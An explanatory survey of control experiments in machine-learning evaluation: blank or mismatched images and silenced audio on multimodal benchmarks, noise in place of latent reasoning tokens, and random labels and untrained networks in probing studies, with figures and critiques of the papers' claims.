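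Ben-Levi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini judge which questions a person would need the image to answer. It classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, which they take as support for the second cause. But it classified 99% of those with non-mirage-like answers the same way, so the result mostly reflects VQA-RAD as a whole rather than the questions with mirage-like answers. They present the two causes as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the representations and checking whether the answers change.

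### Blank images and wrong images

Other tests in 2026 replaced the image instead of leaving it out. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 examples that included unrelated, blank and noisy images. The models' mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. Miah's detector, which uses a separate network to check whether the image fits the question, reduced the rate to 7.5%.

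*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) distinguishes blank images from mismatched ones, which are real images of the right kind but not the one the question is about, such as a different scan. Before they were trained to decline, the models answered confidently in both cases. Training lowered the rate of such answers from 45–88% to 3–18% across 15 training runs on 10 base models. It eliminated confident answers to blank images, and the remaining failures involved mismatched images. The trained models also declined some questions that came with the correct image.

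This kind of training complicates blank-image controls. A model that has learned to decline whenever the image is blank will have a low control score even on questions whose answers it could easily guess from the text. That score therefore doesn't show whether the benchmark requires vision.

GPT-6-astra, a newer frontier model, kept only about 12% of its accuracy on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* without the images and videos. That benchmark is much harder to answer from text alone than the ones in the mirage study, so the low figure doesn't show that newer models are worse at guessing or rely more on images.

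### Music questions without the music

Zang and colleagues gave 11 text-only language models the questions from MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice benchmark about music recordings. The best scored 56.4%, and eight scored above 50%; guessing would score 25%. One of them, Llama 3 8B, beat OpenMU, an audio model built from it. When the researchers replaced the recordings with Gaussian noise, the audio models they could test lost little accuracy, and one improved.

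Some wrong options gave text-only models useful hints. MuChoMusic deliberately includes options that are true of the recording but don't answer the question. One question asks for the genre and offers "Acoustic folk", "Techno", "Features acoustic guitars" and "Indie Folk". "Features acoustic guitars" isn't a genre, but it suggests that the recording has them, which makes techno unlikely. Ten of the 11 text-only models correctly chose indie folk.

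Zang and colleagues kept the recordings, questions and correct answers, and replaced the wrong options. A language model generated many plausible alternatives, and a second, text-only model estimated how likely it was to choose each one. They then selected the options that raised what they call the perceptual index:

(probability of choosing a wrong option) / (probability of choosing any of the options)

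The average index rose from 0.43 to 0.86. Text-only models fell to near chance on the new version, and audio models fell to around chance or below when noise replaced the music. OpenMU now beat Llama 3 8B, as one would expect if hearing the music helped.

A model guessing at random among four options would have an index of 0.75. The index with the new options is 0.86, so they not only remove hints but also steer the text-only model towards wrong answers. This could create a new shortcut if the most plausible-sounding option is now usually wrong. A model that hasn't seen the benchmark would have no reason to avoid that option, but one trained on part of it might learn to, so Brown and colleagues' audit would be worth running on the new version.

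Careful human writing doesn't reliably prevent models from answering questions without the audio. For *HumMusQA* (2026), Weck, Puentes and colleagues had three music-theory experts write 320 four-option questions, answer one another's questions and revise those with implausible options. The models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing without the music.

| Model | Real recording | Noise | Silence |
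| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 64.3% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| Music Flamingo | 58.5% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 55.9% | 37.8% | 39.8% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 42.7% when given no audio and prompted to use its theoretical knowledge. On the questions labelled as needing formal musical training, it scored 50.0% without the recording and 50.5% with it. The comparison is imprecise because there were only about 55 of these questions, but it gives no sign that the recordings helped on the supposedly hardest ones.

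*Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) generated questions directly from musical scores, using templates such as "How many times is the note F present in the alto line?" Even with these questions, accuracy dropped clearly but remained above chance when the music was removed or replaced with noise.

Accuracy fell further on MDAR, also known as CMDAR, a benchmark based on scenes from Chinese films. In *MDAR*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the soundtracks with noise of the same length and found that accuracy approached random guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models they tested, had scored 76.7% with the real audio. The same family of models kept far more of its accuracy on HumMusQA, so the difference probably comes largely from the questions. General knowledge can help identify a likely instrument or genre, but is less useful for working out what two particular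 characters are arguing about.

A model can score near chance on noise even if the answers it does give are right more often than chance. Li and colleagues used text patterns to match each response to an option, so a model would get no credit for replying that it heard only static. If it refused half the questions and answered the other half with 50% accuracy, it would score 25%, the same as random guessing.

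### Silence, noise and unrelated recordings

Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, left the audio out altogether because earlier work had found that silence can itself interfere with a model's output. They tested eight audio models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Share kept | Share kept, chance-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
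| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72% | 42% |

After correcting for chance, MMAU is slightly easier to answer without audio than MMAU-Pro, which has the highest uncorrected average. Scores also vary widely between models. On MMAU without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% and DeSTA-2.5 scored 28.1%. The language model that Audio Flamingo 3 was built from scored 45.5%, so later training seems to have made it better at answering audio questions without audio.

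Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five equal parts and tested each part separately. Of the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, it answered about 96% correctly from at least one part. Having several attempts at each question raises this figure. With five parts and four options, independent guesses would include at least one correct answer 76% of the time. Average accuracy is more informative. On MMAU's music questions, it was 65.9% with the full recording, 64.6% with half of it and 47.1% with none, so half a recording was usually enough.

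A small drop in score without audio can also reflect a weak model. On *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical recordings, removing the audio lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 22.4 points but Audio Flamingo 3's by only 3.1. Audio Flamingo 3 had scored 24.1% with the audio, so its score had little room to fall.

Unrelated recordings are more familiar to models than noise, but they can suggest a wrong answer. *Mizar* (2026) tests two small audio models on MMAU, replacing the original audio with either silence or unrelated recordings of the same general kind. Silence lowered their accuracy by 8.2 and 5.8 points, and unrelated recordings lowered it by 9.2 and 6.5. The extra loss is small, but it is consistent with the unrelated recordings sometimes misleading the models.

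*Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Freeman and Thickstun, 2026) tested models on MusicQA after replacing the correct recording with a random one from the dataset, a choice meant to keep the input similar to what the models normally receive. In MusicQA, models write free-form answers, and a program measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The scores barely changed after the replacement. For Music Flamingo, one standard similarity measure went from 0.880 to 0.875.

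Models scored higher with the random recording in only 4 of Lin and colleagues' 48 comparisons, all for the same model, although the paper says this happened in many cases. The other seven models scored higher with the correct recording on all six measures. This consistency suggests that these models made some use of the music, even though the effect on their scores was tiny.

MusicQA's scoring helps explain the small gap between scores with correct and random recordings. Lin and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reference answers in two ways, once to preserve the meaning and once to make them wrong with as few edits as possible. The wrong versions scored higher than the faithful paraphrases on all six measures. Because the scoring couldn't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a small gap is weak evidence that a model ignores the music. Some questions, such as "Describe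 the music", may also be too vague to have one predictable answer.

They then asked for specific facts, such as the instruments, composer or genre, and compared the answers with known labels. On five of six such tasks, the models did substantially better with the correct recording. On the sixth, time signature, the scores were almost the same with either recording, apparently because the models tended to answer 4/4 regardless of the music.

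## Random tokens in place of learned latent tokens

The controls described so far change a model's input, such as a photograph or a recording. Some models also produce intermediate outputs before they answer, and an experimenter can replace those too.

In latent visual reasoning, a model works on a question about a picture partly in continuous vectors, called latent tokens, instead of words. For example, if the question is which of four shapes matches another after a quarter turn, the model can generate a few latent tokens meant to represent the turned shape, rather than describe it in words, before giving its answer in words. If the latent tokens work as intended, replacing them with noise should make the answers worse.

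### How models learn to produce latent tokens

A language model writes text by converting its last internal representation into a word, then taking that word's embedding as its next input. In latent mode, it skips the conversion and uses the representation itself as its next input. A start marker switches the model into latent mode, and an end marker returns it to text after perhaps 6 to 12 latent tokens.

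During training, the latent tokens need something to aim for. Each example therefore comes with an intermediate image, which is often a close-up of the part of the picture that contains the answer. The developers convert this image into *K* target vectors, which researchers call oracle tokens and which are called ideal tokens here. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, write the usual training loss as

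−(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | earlier words, *z*, *x*) + *γ* × (1/*K*) Σ ℓ(*ẑ*ₖ, *z**ₖ)

The first term is the ordinary next-word loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each correct word *y*ₜ, given the input *x* and the latent tokens *z*. The second term is the average distance ℓ between the generated tokens *ẑ* and the ideal tokens *z**, weighted by *γ*. Developers later drop the second term and train only for correct answers, typically with reinforcement learning.

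Neither part requires the answer to depend on the latent tokens. The first can be low whenever the answer is right, and the model still has the original picture to work from. The second affects only what the tokens look like. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (Luo, Dugad and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that a model whose answer probabilities are the same for every possible *z* can reach nearly the same next-word loss as one that uses *z*.

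### Replacing the tokens in four models

Viveiros and colleagues tested four such designs: LVR, Monet, ILVR and their own LanteRn. They tested two of these in two versions, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one after reinforcement learning (RL). At test time, they replaced the latent tokens with tokens computed from an unrelated image, with Gaussian noise or with zeros, or removed them so that the end marker came straight after the start marker. They also tried the ideal tokens. The table shows accuracy on VisCoT, a dataset that marks the image region needed for each answer and that three of the designs used heavily in training.

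| Model | Own tokens | Ideal | Unrelated image | Noise | Zeros | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LanteRn (SFT) | 78% | 79% | 78% | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| LanteRn (RL) | 83% | 83% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| LVR | 73% | 77% | 73% | 74% | 76% | 78% |
| ILVR | 62% | 63% | 64% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| Monet (SFT) | 76% | 77% | 75% | 71% | 41% | 78% |
| Monet (RL) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 82% | 85% | 83% |

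LanteRn (SFT) scored between 78% and 80% whatever its latent tokens contained. Even ideal tokens didn't help, so poor token quality can't fully explain the lack of effect. LVR gained 4 points from ideal tokens but 5 from having no tokens at all, so the gain from ideal tokens isn't evidence that it used their content.

Monet (SFT) scored 76% with its own latent tokens, 78% with the tokens skipped, and 75% with tokens from an unrelated image, but only 41% when zeros replaced them. The zeros must therefore have disrupted the model in some way other than by removing content it needed. Without the skipped-token and unrelated-image tests, the drop to 41% would have looked like strong evidence that the model needed the tokens' content.

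A replacement that lowers a model's score on one benchmark can leave it nearly unchanged on another. On GQA, another set of questions about pictures, Monet (SFT) scored 70.2% with its own tokens, 69.8% with tokens from an unrelated image, 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with the tokens skipped. Only the test with an unrelated image's tokens revealed that the model did not need the right content. An experimenter who had tried only skipping would have reached opposite conclusions about this model on the two benchmarks.

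Viveiros and colleagues therefore count a model as relying on its latent tokens only if it does significantly better with them than with every replacement. None of the 18 combinations of six model versions and three benchmarks met this standard. The standard is hard to meet on the two smaller benchmarks, which have only 265 and 191 questions. Using four replacements also gives four chances for one to score well by luck. The VisCoT results are stronger evidence because they come from 3,000 questions. ILVR lost a significant 2.9 points there with zeros and 2.2 with the tokens skipped, but gained 1.3 with tokens from an unrelated image.

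A replacement test also provides almost no evidence about whether a model uses latent tokens if the model rarely generates them. ILVR, for example, scored 83.9% on GQA in every condition but generated latent tokens for only 1.1% of the questions. The clearest exceptions to the general pattern came from Monet on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles. Monet (SFT) scored 36.3% with its own tokens and at most 31.1% with a replacement, but even 36.3% is below the 38.5% from always choosing the most common option.

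### Training tasks that require the tokens

As a positive control, Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on two tasks where the ideal tokens contained information that was missing from the picture or hard to extract from it.

In the first, they masked the relevant region of each picture but still computed the ideal tokens from the unmasked region. The second used Tetris-like shapes. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation and has to choose which of four options shows a third shape after the same rotation.

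| Tokens at test time | Ordinary pictures | Region masked | Tetris-like shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| The model's own | – | – | 33% |
| Pause tokens (separately trained model) | 79% | 59% | 34% |

When the region was masked, replacing the ideal tokens lowered the score by 14 to 16 points, so the test can detect a model that uses their content. But the model could not have generated such tokens itself, because its input no longer contained the necessary information.

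On the Tetris-like task, ideal tokens raised accuracy from about chance (25%) to 86%. In their printed sample, Viveiros and colleagues label the intermediate image as the third shape after the correct rotation, so the ideal tokens seem to hold a compressed picture of the right answer. The 86% shows that the model can read such a picture and match it to an option, which is easier than working out the rotation. With tokens it generated itself, the model scored 33%. With 400 test questions, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so 33% can't be distinguished from the 30% it scored with tokens from an unrelated image.

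### Bypassed tokens and collapsed tokens

Viveiros and colleagues diagnose two separate problems, the first of which is that models bypass their latent tokens. The ideal tokens usually encode a crop of a picture the model already has, so the model gains little by learning to use them.

The second is that the generated tokens are nearly the same for every question. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tokens that LanteRn (SFT) generated for different VisCoT questions had an average similarity of 0.98, against 0.60 for the ideal tokens. For LVR the figures were 0.85 and 0.22. Viveiros and colleagues also ranked the ideal tokens of 300 questions by their similarity to each generated set. The matching ideal tokens were in the top ten for only 5.7% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 3.3% by chance.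 Monet is a partial exception, because its ideal tokens are also nearly identical to one another, with a similarity of 0.96.

The retrained LanteRn had only one of the two problems on the Tetris-like task. It did depend on its tokens, but those it generated had a similarity of 0.98, so they gave it little information.

Part of the collapse comes from errors that build up as each token feeds into the next. The similarity between LVR's seventh token and its ideal counterpart was 0.43, and it rose to 0.48 when the six tokens before it were ideal. But even the first token reached just 0.48, so accumulated errors explain only a small part of the mismatch.

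Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, conclude instead that latent tokens become more informative during training, but that training for correct answers leads the model to rely directly on the picture and make little use of them. They gave tokens from successive stages of training to the original model, with its weights unchanged. Its accuracy rose steadily as the tokens came from later stages, while the accuracy of the model in training fluctuated.

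Highly similar tokens could still carry information in their small differences. Suppose every token consists of a shared part of length 7 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles. Any two tokens then have a similarity of 49/50, or 0.98, even though their individual parts have nothing in common. Giving the original model late-stage tokens from the wrong questions would test whether the rise in accuracy depends on the tokens' content.

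### Swapped contents, markers and written reasoning

Other groups found similarly weak effects with different replacements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, replaced every latent token in Monet with the same vector across all positions and questions. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. They also replaced the latent tokens in another model, Mirage, with noise that matched the tokens' mean and standard deviation, again with little effect. However, one version of Mirage failed when the replacement values were close to zero, because it started repeating itself.

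Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model to describe the intermediate images in words. Its V* score fell from 85.9% to 22.5% when a second language model rewrote the descriptions to lead to a wrong answer. This drop can't be fairly compared with the effect of replacing latent tokens with noise, because noise doesn't point to any particular answer.

Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the same changes to latent tokens and written reasoning. In four models, they removed one or the other, replaced it with material from another example, or shuffled its order. They measured the log-probability of the model's original answer, which can show a loss of confidence even if the answer stays the same. In most conditions, changing the written reasoning lowered the log-probability more than changing the latent tokens did.

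For Mirage, they plotted the log-probability after each change against the one before and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that the effect did not vary with the starting value, but an equal drop in log-probability on every example would not change the slope. Removal gave a slope of 0.87 for latent tokens and 0.59 for text, based on only 39 examples. Swapping gave 0.94 for latent tokens and 0.92 for text, so the difference between them nearly disappeared.

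This method keeps the later text fixed, and that text may already contain whatever the latent tokens contributed. Luo and colleagues therefore also altered a latent block and had the model regenerate everything after it. In a model with standard training, this changed 15–17% of the answers but didn't lower accuracy, so the latent tokens influenced some answers without making them more accurate overall.

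*Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the contents of latent tokens separately from the markers around them. Across six versions of three designs, replacing the contents changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Setting the markers to zero lowered it by 58.5 and 65.1 points in two versions, which kept opening new latent blocks without finishing. Overwriting the markers along with the contents would have made the contents look essential. In most versions of two of the designs, the markers alone were enough to get the right answer on 78–100% of the questions that a model answered correctly with a latent block but not without one.

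They then transplanted latent states from one question to another. The models gave the donor question's answer 5.3% to 12.7% of the time, which the paper describes as below the 25% expected by chance. But the 25% figure assumes the models were guessing, and they averaged about two-thirds correct on the four benchmarks. If the three wrong options were chosen equally often in the remaining third, each would be chosen about 11% of the time without any transplant. The observed rates are therefore close to what would be expected if the transplants had no effect.

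In another test, Guo and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank one and inserted latent tokens that the same model had generated with the original picture as input. One version scored 84.5% with the original picture, 22.8% with a blank one, and 27.6% with a blank one plus the tokens. The tokens recovered only 7.8% of the drop in score, though the estimate is imprecise because few examples were usable.

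### Making the tokens the only route to the image

If models neglect latent tokens because they have direct access to the picture, one remedy is to block that access. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) added 16 latent tokens after each question in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*. These are learned placeholders that collect information as they pass through the model's layers, so the model doesn't generate them one by one. In the first stage of training, only these tokens had access to the picture, so any visual information used in the answer had to come through them. The second stage restored normal access.

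Li, Shang and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same tokens but skipped the first stage of training. Both models had to choose which of two boxes locates an object better. When the direct route to the picture was blocked at test time, the model with the restricted training scored 70.49% and the other 43.44%. Removing the tokens as well, which left no route to the picture, also gave 43.44%. The percentages correspond to 122 questions, so 43.44% is within sampling error of the 50% expected by chance. Only the restricted training had put visual information into the tokens.

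With normal access to the picture, removing the tokens lowered the first model's score from 83.61% to 76.23% and left the second's at 79.51%. The first model had come to depend on its tokens so much that it did worse without them than the second model, which had never used them. The 7-point drop therefore overstates the tokens' benefit. With its tokens, the first model beat the second by 4.1 points, or five questions. It led by 3.6 and 9.6 points on two other tasks.

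In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) replaced the latent tokens of an existing model, UniVLR, with noise, tokens from a blank image, or tokens from an example with a different answer. Its score changed by at most 0.5 points. They then blocked every route from the image to the answer except the latent tokens. Under this restriction, LVR fell from 81.2% to 35.6% on V*, and retraining such models with the restriction in place didn't restore comparable performance. Their own model, CVRR, scored 81.2% under the same restriction.

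CVRR's latent state starts as the model's representation of the question after the picture has influenced it through some 20 layers. In the unmodified model, this representation alone gave 75.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the full internal state. So the latent state is necessary by construction, but it begins with almost everything the model needs from the picture. The later steps also appear to help, since a version retrained without repeated access to the visual information scored 12 points lower on V*.

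Luo and colleagues left the direct route open and instead trained a model, AnchorSim, to make different predictions with and without its latent tokens. Altering the tokens then changed 29–37% of its answers and lowered its accuracy by up to 9 points. This training rewards sensitivity to the tokens, so greater sensitivity doesn't show that they contain anything helpful. The rise in average accuracy across nine benchmarks, from 59.7% to 62.4%, is better evidence. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports a model whose answers depend more on the tokens they attend to most.

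The earlier, standard training stage had raised the same average much further, from 48.9% to 59.7%, although the resulting model depended little on its latent tokens. About two-thirds of that rise came from one maze-planning benchmark, and the training data included mazes of the same kind.

### Extra computation and pause tokens

Latent tokens could help even if their content is useless, because each additional token passes through all the model's layers and later tokens can use the results. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes filler tokens as meaningless tokens that let a model do more computation before it answers.

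*Think before you speak* (2023) introduces the pause token. Its method inserts copies of this token at random points in the training text and does not train the model to predict them. To use pause tokens as a control, an experimenter trains a new model with a pause token wherever the original has a latent token, so that both models take the same number of steps. The difference in performance between the two estimates the value of the latent content, and the difference between the pause-token model and one with no extra tokens estimates the value of the additional steps.

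In the LanteRn experiments, the model scored 79% on ordinary pictures with either pause tokens or ideal tokens. On the Tetris-like task, it scored 34% with pause tokens and 86% with ideal tokens, so the tokens' content accounted for 52 points. With its own tokens the model scored 33%, so they gave no measurable benefit beyond that of the extra steps. The extra steps don't seem to matter much on ordinary pictures either, since LanteRn did equally well with its tokens skipped.

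A related control by Li, Chen and colleagues suggests that much of the improvement comes from the training data. They fine-tuned Monet's underlying model on Monet's data, with a single placeholder for each intermediate image. The model's V* score rose from 76.4% to 82.7%, close to Monet's published 83.3%.

Results for latent reasoning in text are more mixed. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut, a method that feeds a language model's internal states back in as "thoughts". Their control followed the same training schedule but used learned pause tokens instead. They applied both methods to GPT-2 small, then removed the extra tokens at test time.

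| Task | Coconut | Thoughts removed | Pause tokens | Pause tokens removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following links in a graph | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Arithmetic | 35.7% | 7.7% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On arithmetic, Coconut beat the pause-token model by 9.3 points, which is a reasonable estimate of how much feeding the states back in helped. Removing the thoughts lowered the score by 28 points, about three times as much, because the trained model had come to rely on them.

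Removing the thoughts made almost no difference on the graph task. Aswal and colleagues warn that the thoughts may still have had an effect when present, because a model may have a second way to reach the same answer. They therefore ran the model on an altered question and restored its internal states from the original question at selected positions. On this task, restoring the states for the question brought back the original answer, but restoring the thoughts did not help. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) cut latent reasoning short in text models and also found evidence that performance gains came from the training procedure rather than the additional tokens.

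Pause tokens are an imperfect control for computation because they also change how a model learns. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found on an artificial task that training with pause tokens overwrote about a quarter as much of what a model had previously learned as training without them, for the same final performance on the new material. A model with pause tokens could therefore beat one without them because it forgot less in training, even if the extra steps didn't help it answer.

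## Random labels and untrained networks in probing studies

Replacing a model's latent tokens tests whether its answers depend on them. Probing measures what information someone could extract from a model's internal representations, whether or not the model uses it.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic procedure. A researcher runs a trained model on labelled examples and records its representation of each one at some layer. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from these representations, and test it on new examples. In part-of-speech tagging, a common test case, each example is a word in a sentence and its label is a part of speech, such as noun or verb. If the probe does well, that does not by itself show that the model has learned about parts of speech.

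But the probe also learns from labelled data. Suppose a representation contained only the identity of each word, in scrambled form. A flexible enough probe could identify the word and learn from the training labels that "dog" is a noun. It would score well, even though the grammatical information came from the labels. On a standard set of English newspaper text, giving each word its most common tag is right 89.9% of the time.

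Researchers measure how much a probe can achieve this way by giving it representations from an untrained network or replacing the labels with random ones.

### Probing a network with random weights

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained the LSTMs on tasks such as translation and predicting the next word, and used untrained LSTMs with random initial weights as a baseline. The probe had to choose among 45 tags. The table shows its accuracy on the better of the two LSTM layers.

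| Labelled data for the probe | Network trained as a language model | Untrained network | Most common tag for each word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 96.9% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3.2 points behind. Its random weights combine each word with its neighbours in a fixed way, so different combinations of words produce different representations. Given enough labels, a probe can memorise which combinations go with which tags. With 1% of the labels, the probe was trained on too few combinations and did worse than the simple rule.

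To test this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its representation. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from making neighbouring words easier to identify.

Changing the amount of labelled data can also reverse a comparison. With the full data, autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) all scored 93.1% or less, below the untrained network. With 1% of the data, they scored about 79–82%, above the untrained network's 74.5%.

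### Random labels that a probe can memorise

The simplest way to randomise labels is to shuffle them among the examples and retrain the probe. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with 13 language models and a label with three possible values. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, almost exactly chance.

The drop shows that the real labels are related to the representations, which is also what a permutation test checks. It doesn't show how much the probe can memorise, because memorising one example's random label doesn't help the probe predict another's. Even an extremely powerful probe would score at chance on new examples.

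Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this by attaching random labels to words instead of examples. They built their control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, making each tag about as common as it is in the real data.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and test sentences.
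4. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations, using the new labels.
5. Test it on new sentences.

For the sentence "Dogs bark loudly", the labels might be:

| | Dogs | bark | loudly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Real label** | Noun | Verb | Adverb |
| **Control label** | Preposition | Adjective | Noun |

In "Tree bark peels", the real label of "bark" changes to noun, but its control label is still adjective. Grammar doesn't help predict the control label. To get it right reliably, the probe has to identify the word from its representation and have memorized the arbitrary label. It can only guess the control labels of words that were not in the training sentences.

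Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang calculated it for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. Some of the probes were linear, meaning they scored each tag with a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The others had a hidden layer, which let them learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
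| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the control tags. That probe's 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%, because the larger probe could learn arbitrary tags almost as well. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off parts of them during training. It didn't help, and with moderate dropout the large probe's selectivity was 4.1.

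Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's score comes from the representation and how much from memorising. The linear probe reached 71.2% on random labels, where it could succeed only by memorising. On the real task, it may have found an easier rule. Similarly, a model given both sentences in an inference test may not use the shortcuts that a hypothesis-only model has to learn.

Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for predicting dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that another word depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. In the control, each word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The negative selectivity doesn't show that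 ELMo lacks grammatical information, because the probe only had to learn which of three simple rules applied to each word in the control.

### The layers of ELMo in two different orders

Hewitt and Liang then used linear probes to compare ELMo's two layers and an untrained network on part-of-speech tagging. The control scores in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Representation | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
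| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes are most accurate on layer 1 and most selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do slightly better on layer 1 because words are easier to identify there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. This would explain the higher accuracy even if layer 1 doesn't represent parts of speech better, and they leave open which layer does.

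The selectivity figures can't settle that question. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the control tags, so selectivity rises only because control accuracy falls. Suppose layer 1 were altered so that "dog" and "cat" became indistinguishable but both were still clearly nouns. Accuracy on the real tags would barely change and accuracy on the control tags would fall, so selectivity would rise even though the layer contained no more grammatical information than before. Higher selectivity may therefore mean only that word identity is harder to recover.

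Selectivity is more useful for comparing ELMo with the untrained network. With the large hidden layer, the untrained network scored 97.1% on the real tags and ELMo's layer 2 scored 97.0%, so accuracy alone showed no benefit from training. Selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for layer 2. Words are harder to identify from layer 2, so a probe that does equally well there probably relies more on other information, such as grammar.

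This "untrained" network kept ELMo's trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers that add context, whereas Zhang and Bowman's baseline was random throughout. Comparing ELMo with it therefore shows what the trained context layers add, and this baseline is harder to beat than a fully random one.

The ranking of the two layers doesn't always reverse. To predict dependency edges, Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single weight matrix, and a probe with one hidden layer.

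| Representation | Bilinear accuracy | Bilinear selectivity | Hidden-layer accuracy | Hidden-layer selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 79.9% | −4.3 | 86.5% | −9.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 89.7% | 6.7 | 92.5% | −1.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 84.5% | 6.2 | 89.5% | 1.4 |

The paper describes layer 2 as consistently more selective than layer 1 across all probes, but its table contradicts this. With the bilinear probe, layer 1 has higher accuracy and slightly higher selectivity, 6.7 against 6.2. Without error bars, the half-point difference may be noise, but it gives no sign that layer 2 is more selective with this probe.

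### The argument for using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to choosing probes for their selectivity. They argue that the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, which is how much a representation *R* reduces uncertainty about a label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe *q* provides an upper limit. Its average loss on new examples, the cross-entropy, estimates

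*H*_q(*T* | *R*) = *H*(*T* | *R*) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Subtracting the loss from *H*(*T*) therefore gives an estimate that, apart from sampling error, is never too high. The best probe gives the closest estimate, and restraining it only makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the information. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why selectivity should penalise memorising, which is part of how people learn words.

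They use the same argument to conclude that a perfect probe could not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one if both gave every sentence a different representation. Someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from either network's representations, so both contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. In practice, probes learn from limited data, and Zhang and Bowman's results with 1% of the labels show how much that matters.

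### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but they alter the representation rather than the labels. A control function *c* removes part of the information in *R*. The ones they tested replace a word's representation in its sentence with a fixed vector for that word, so the context is lost. Processing a representation can't add information about the label, so *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) can't exceed *I*(*T*; *R*). The difference is the gain:

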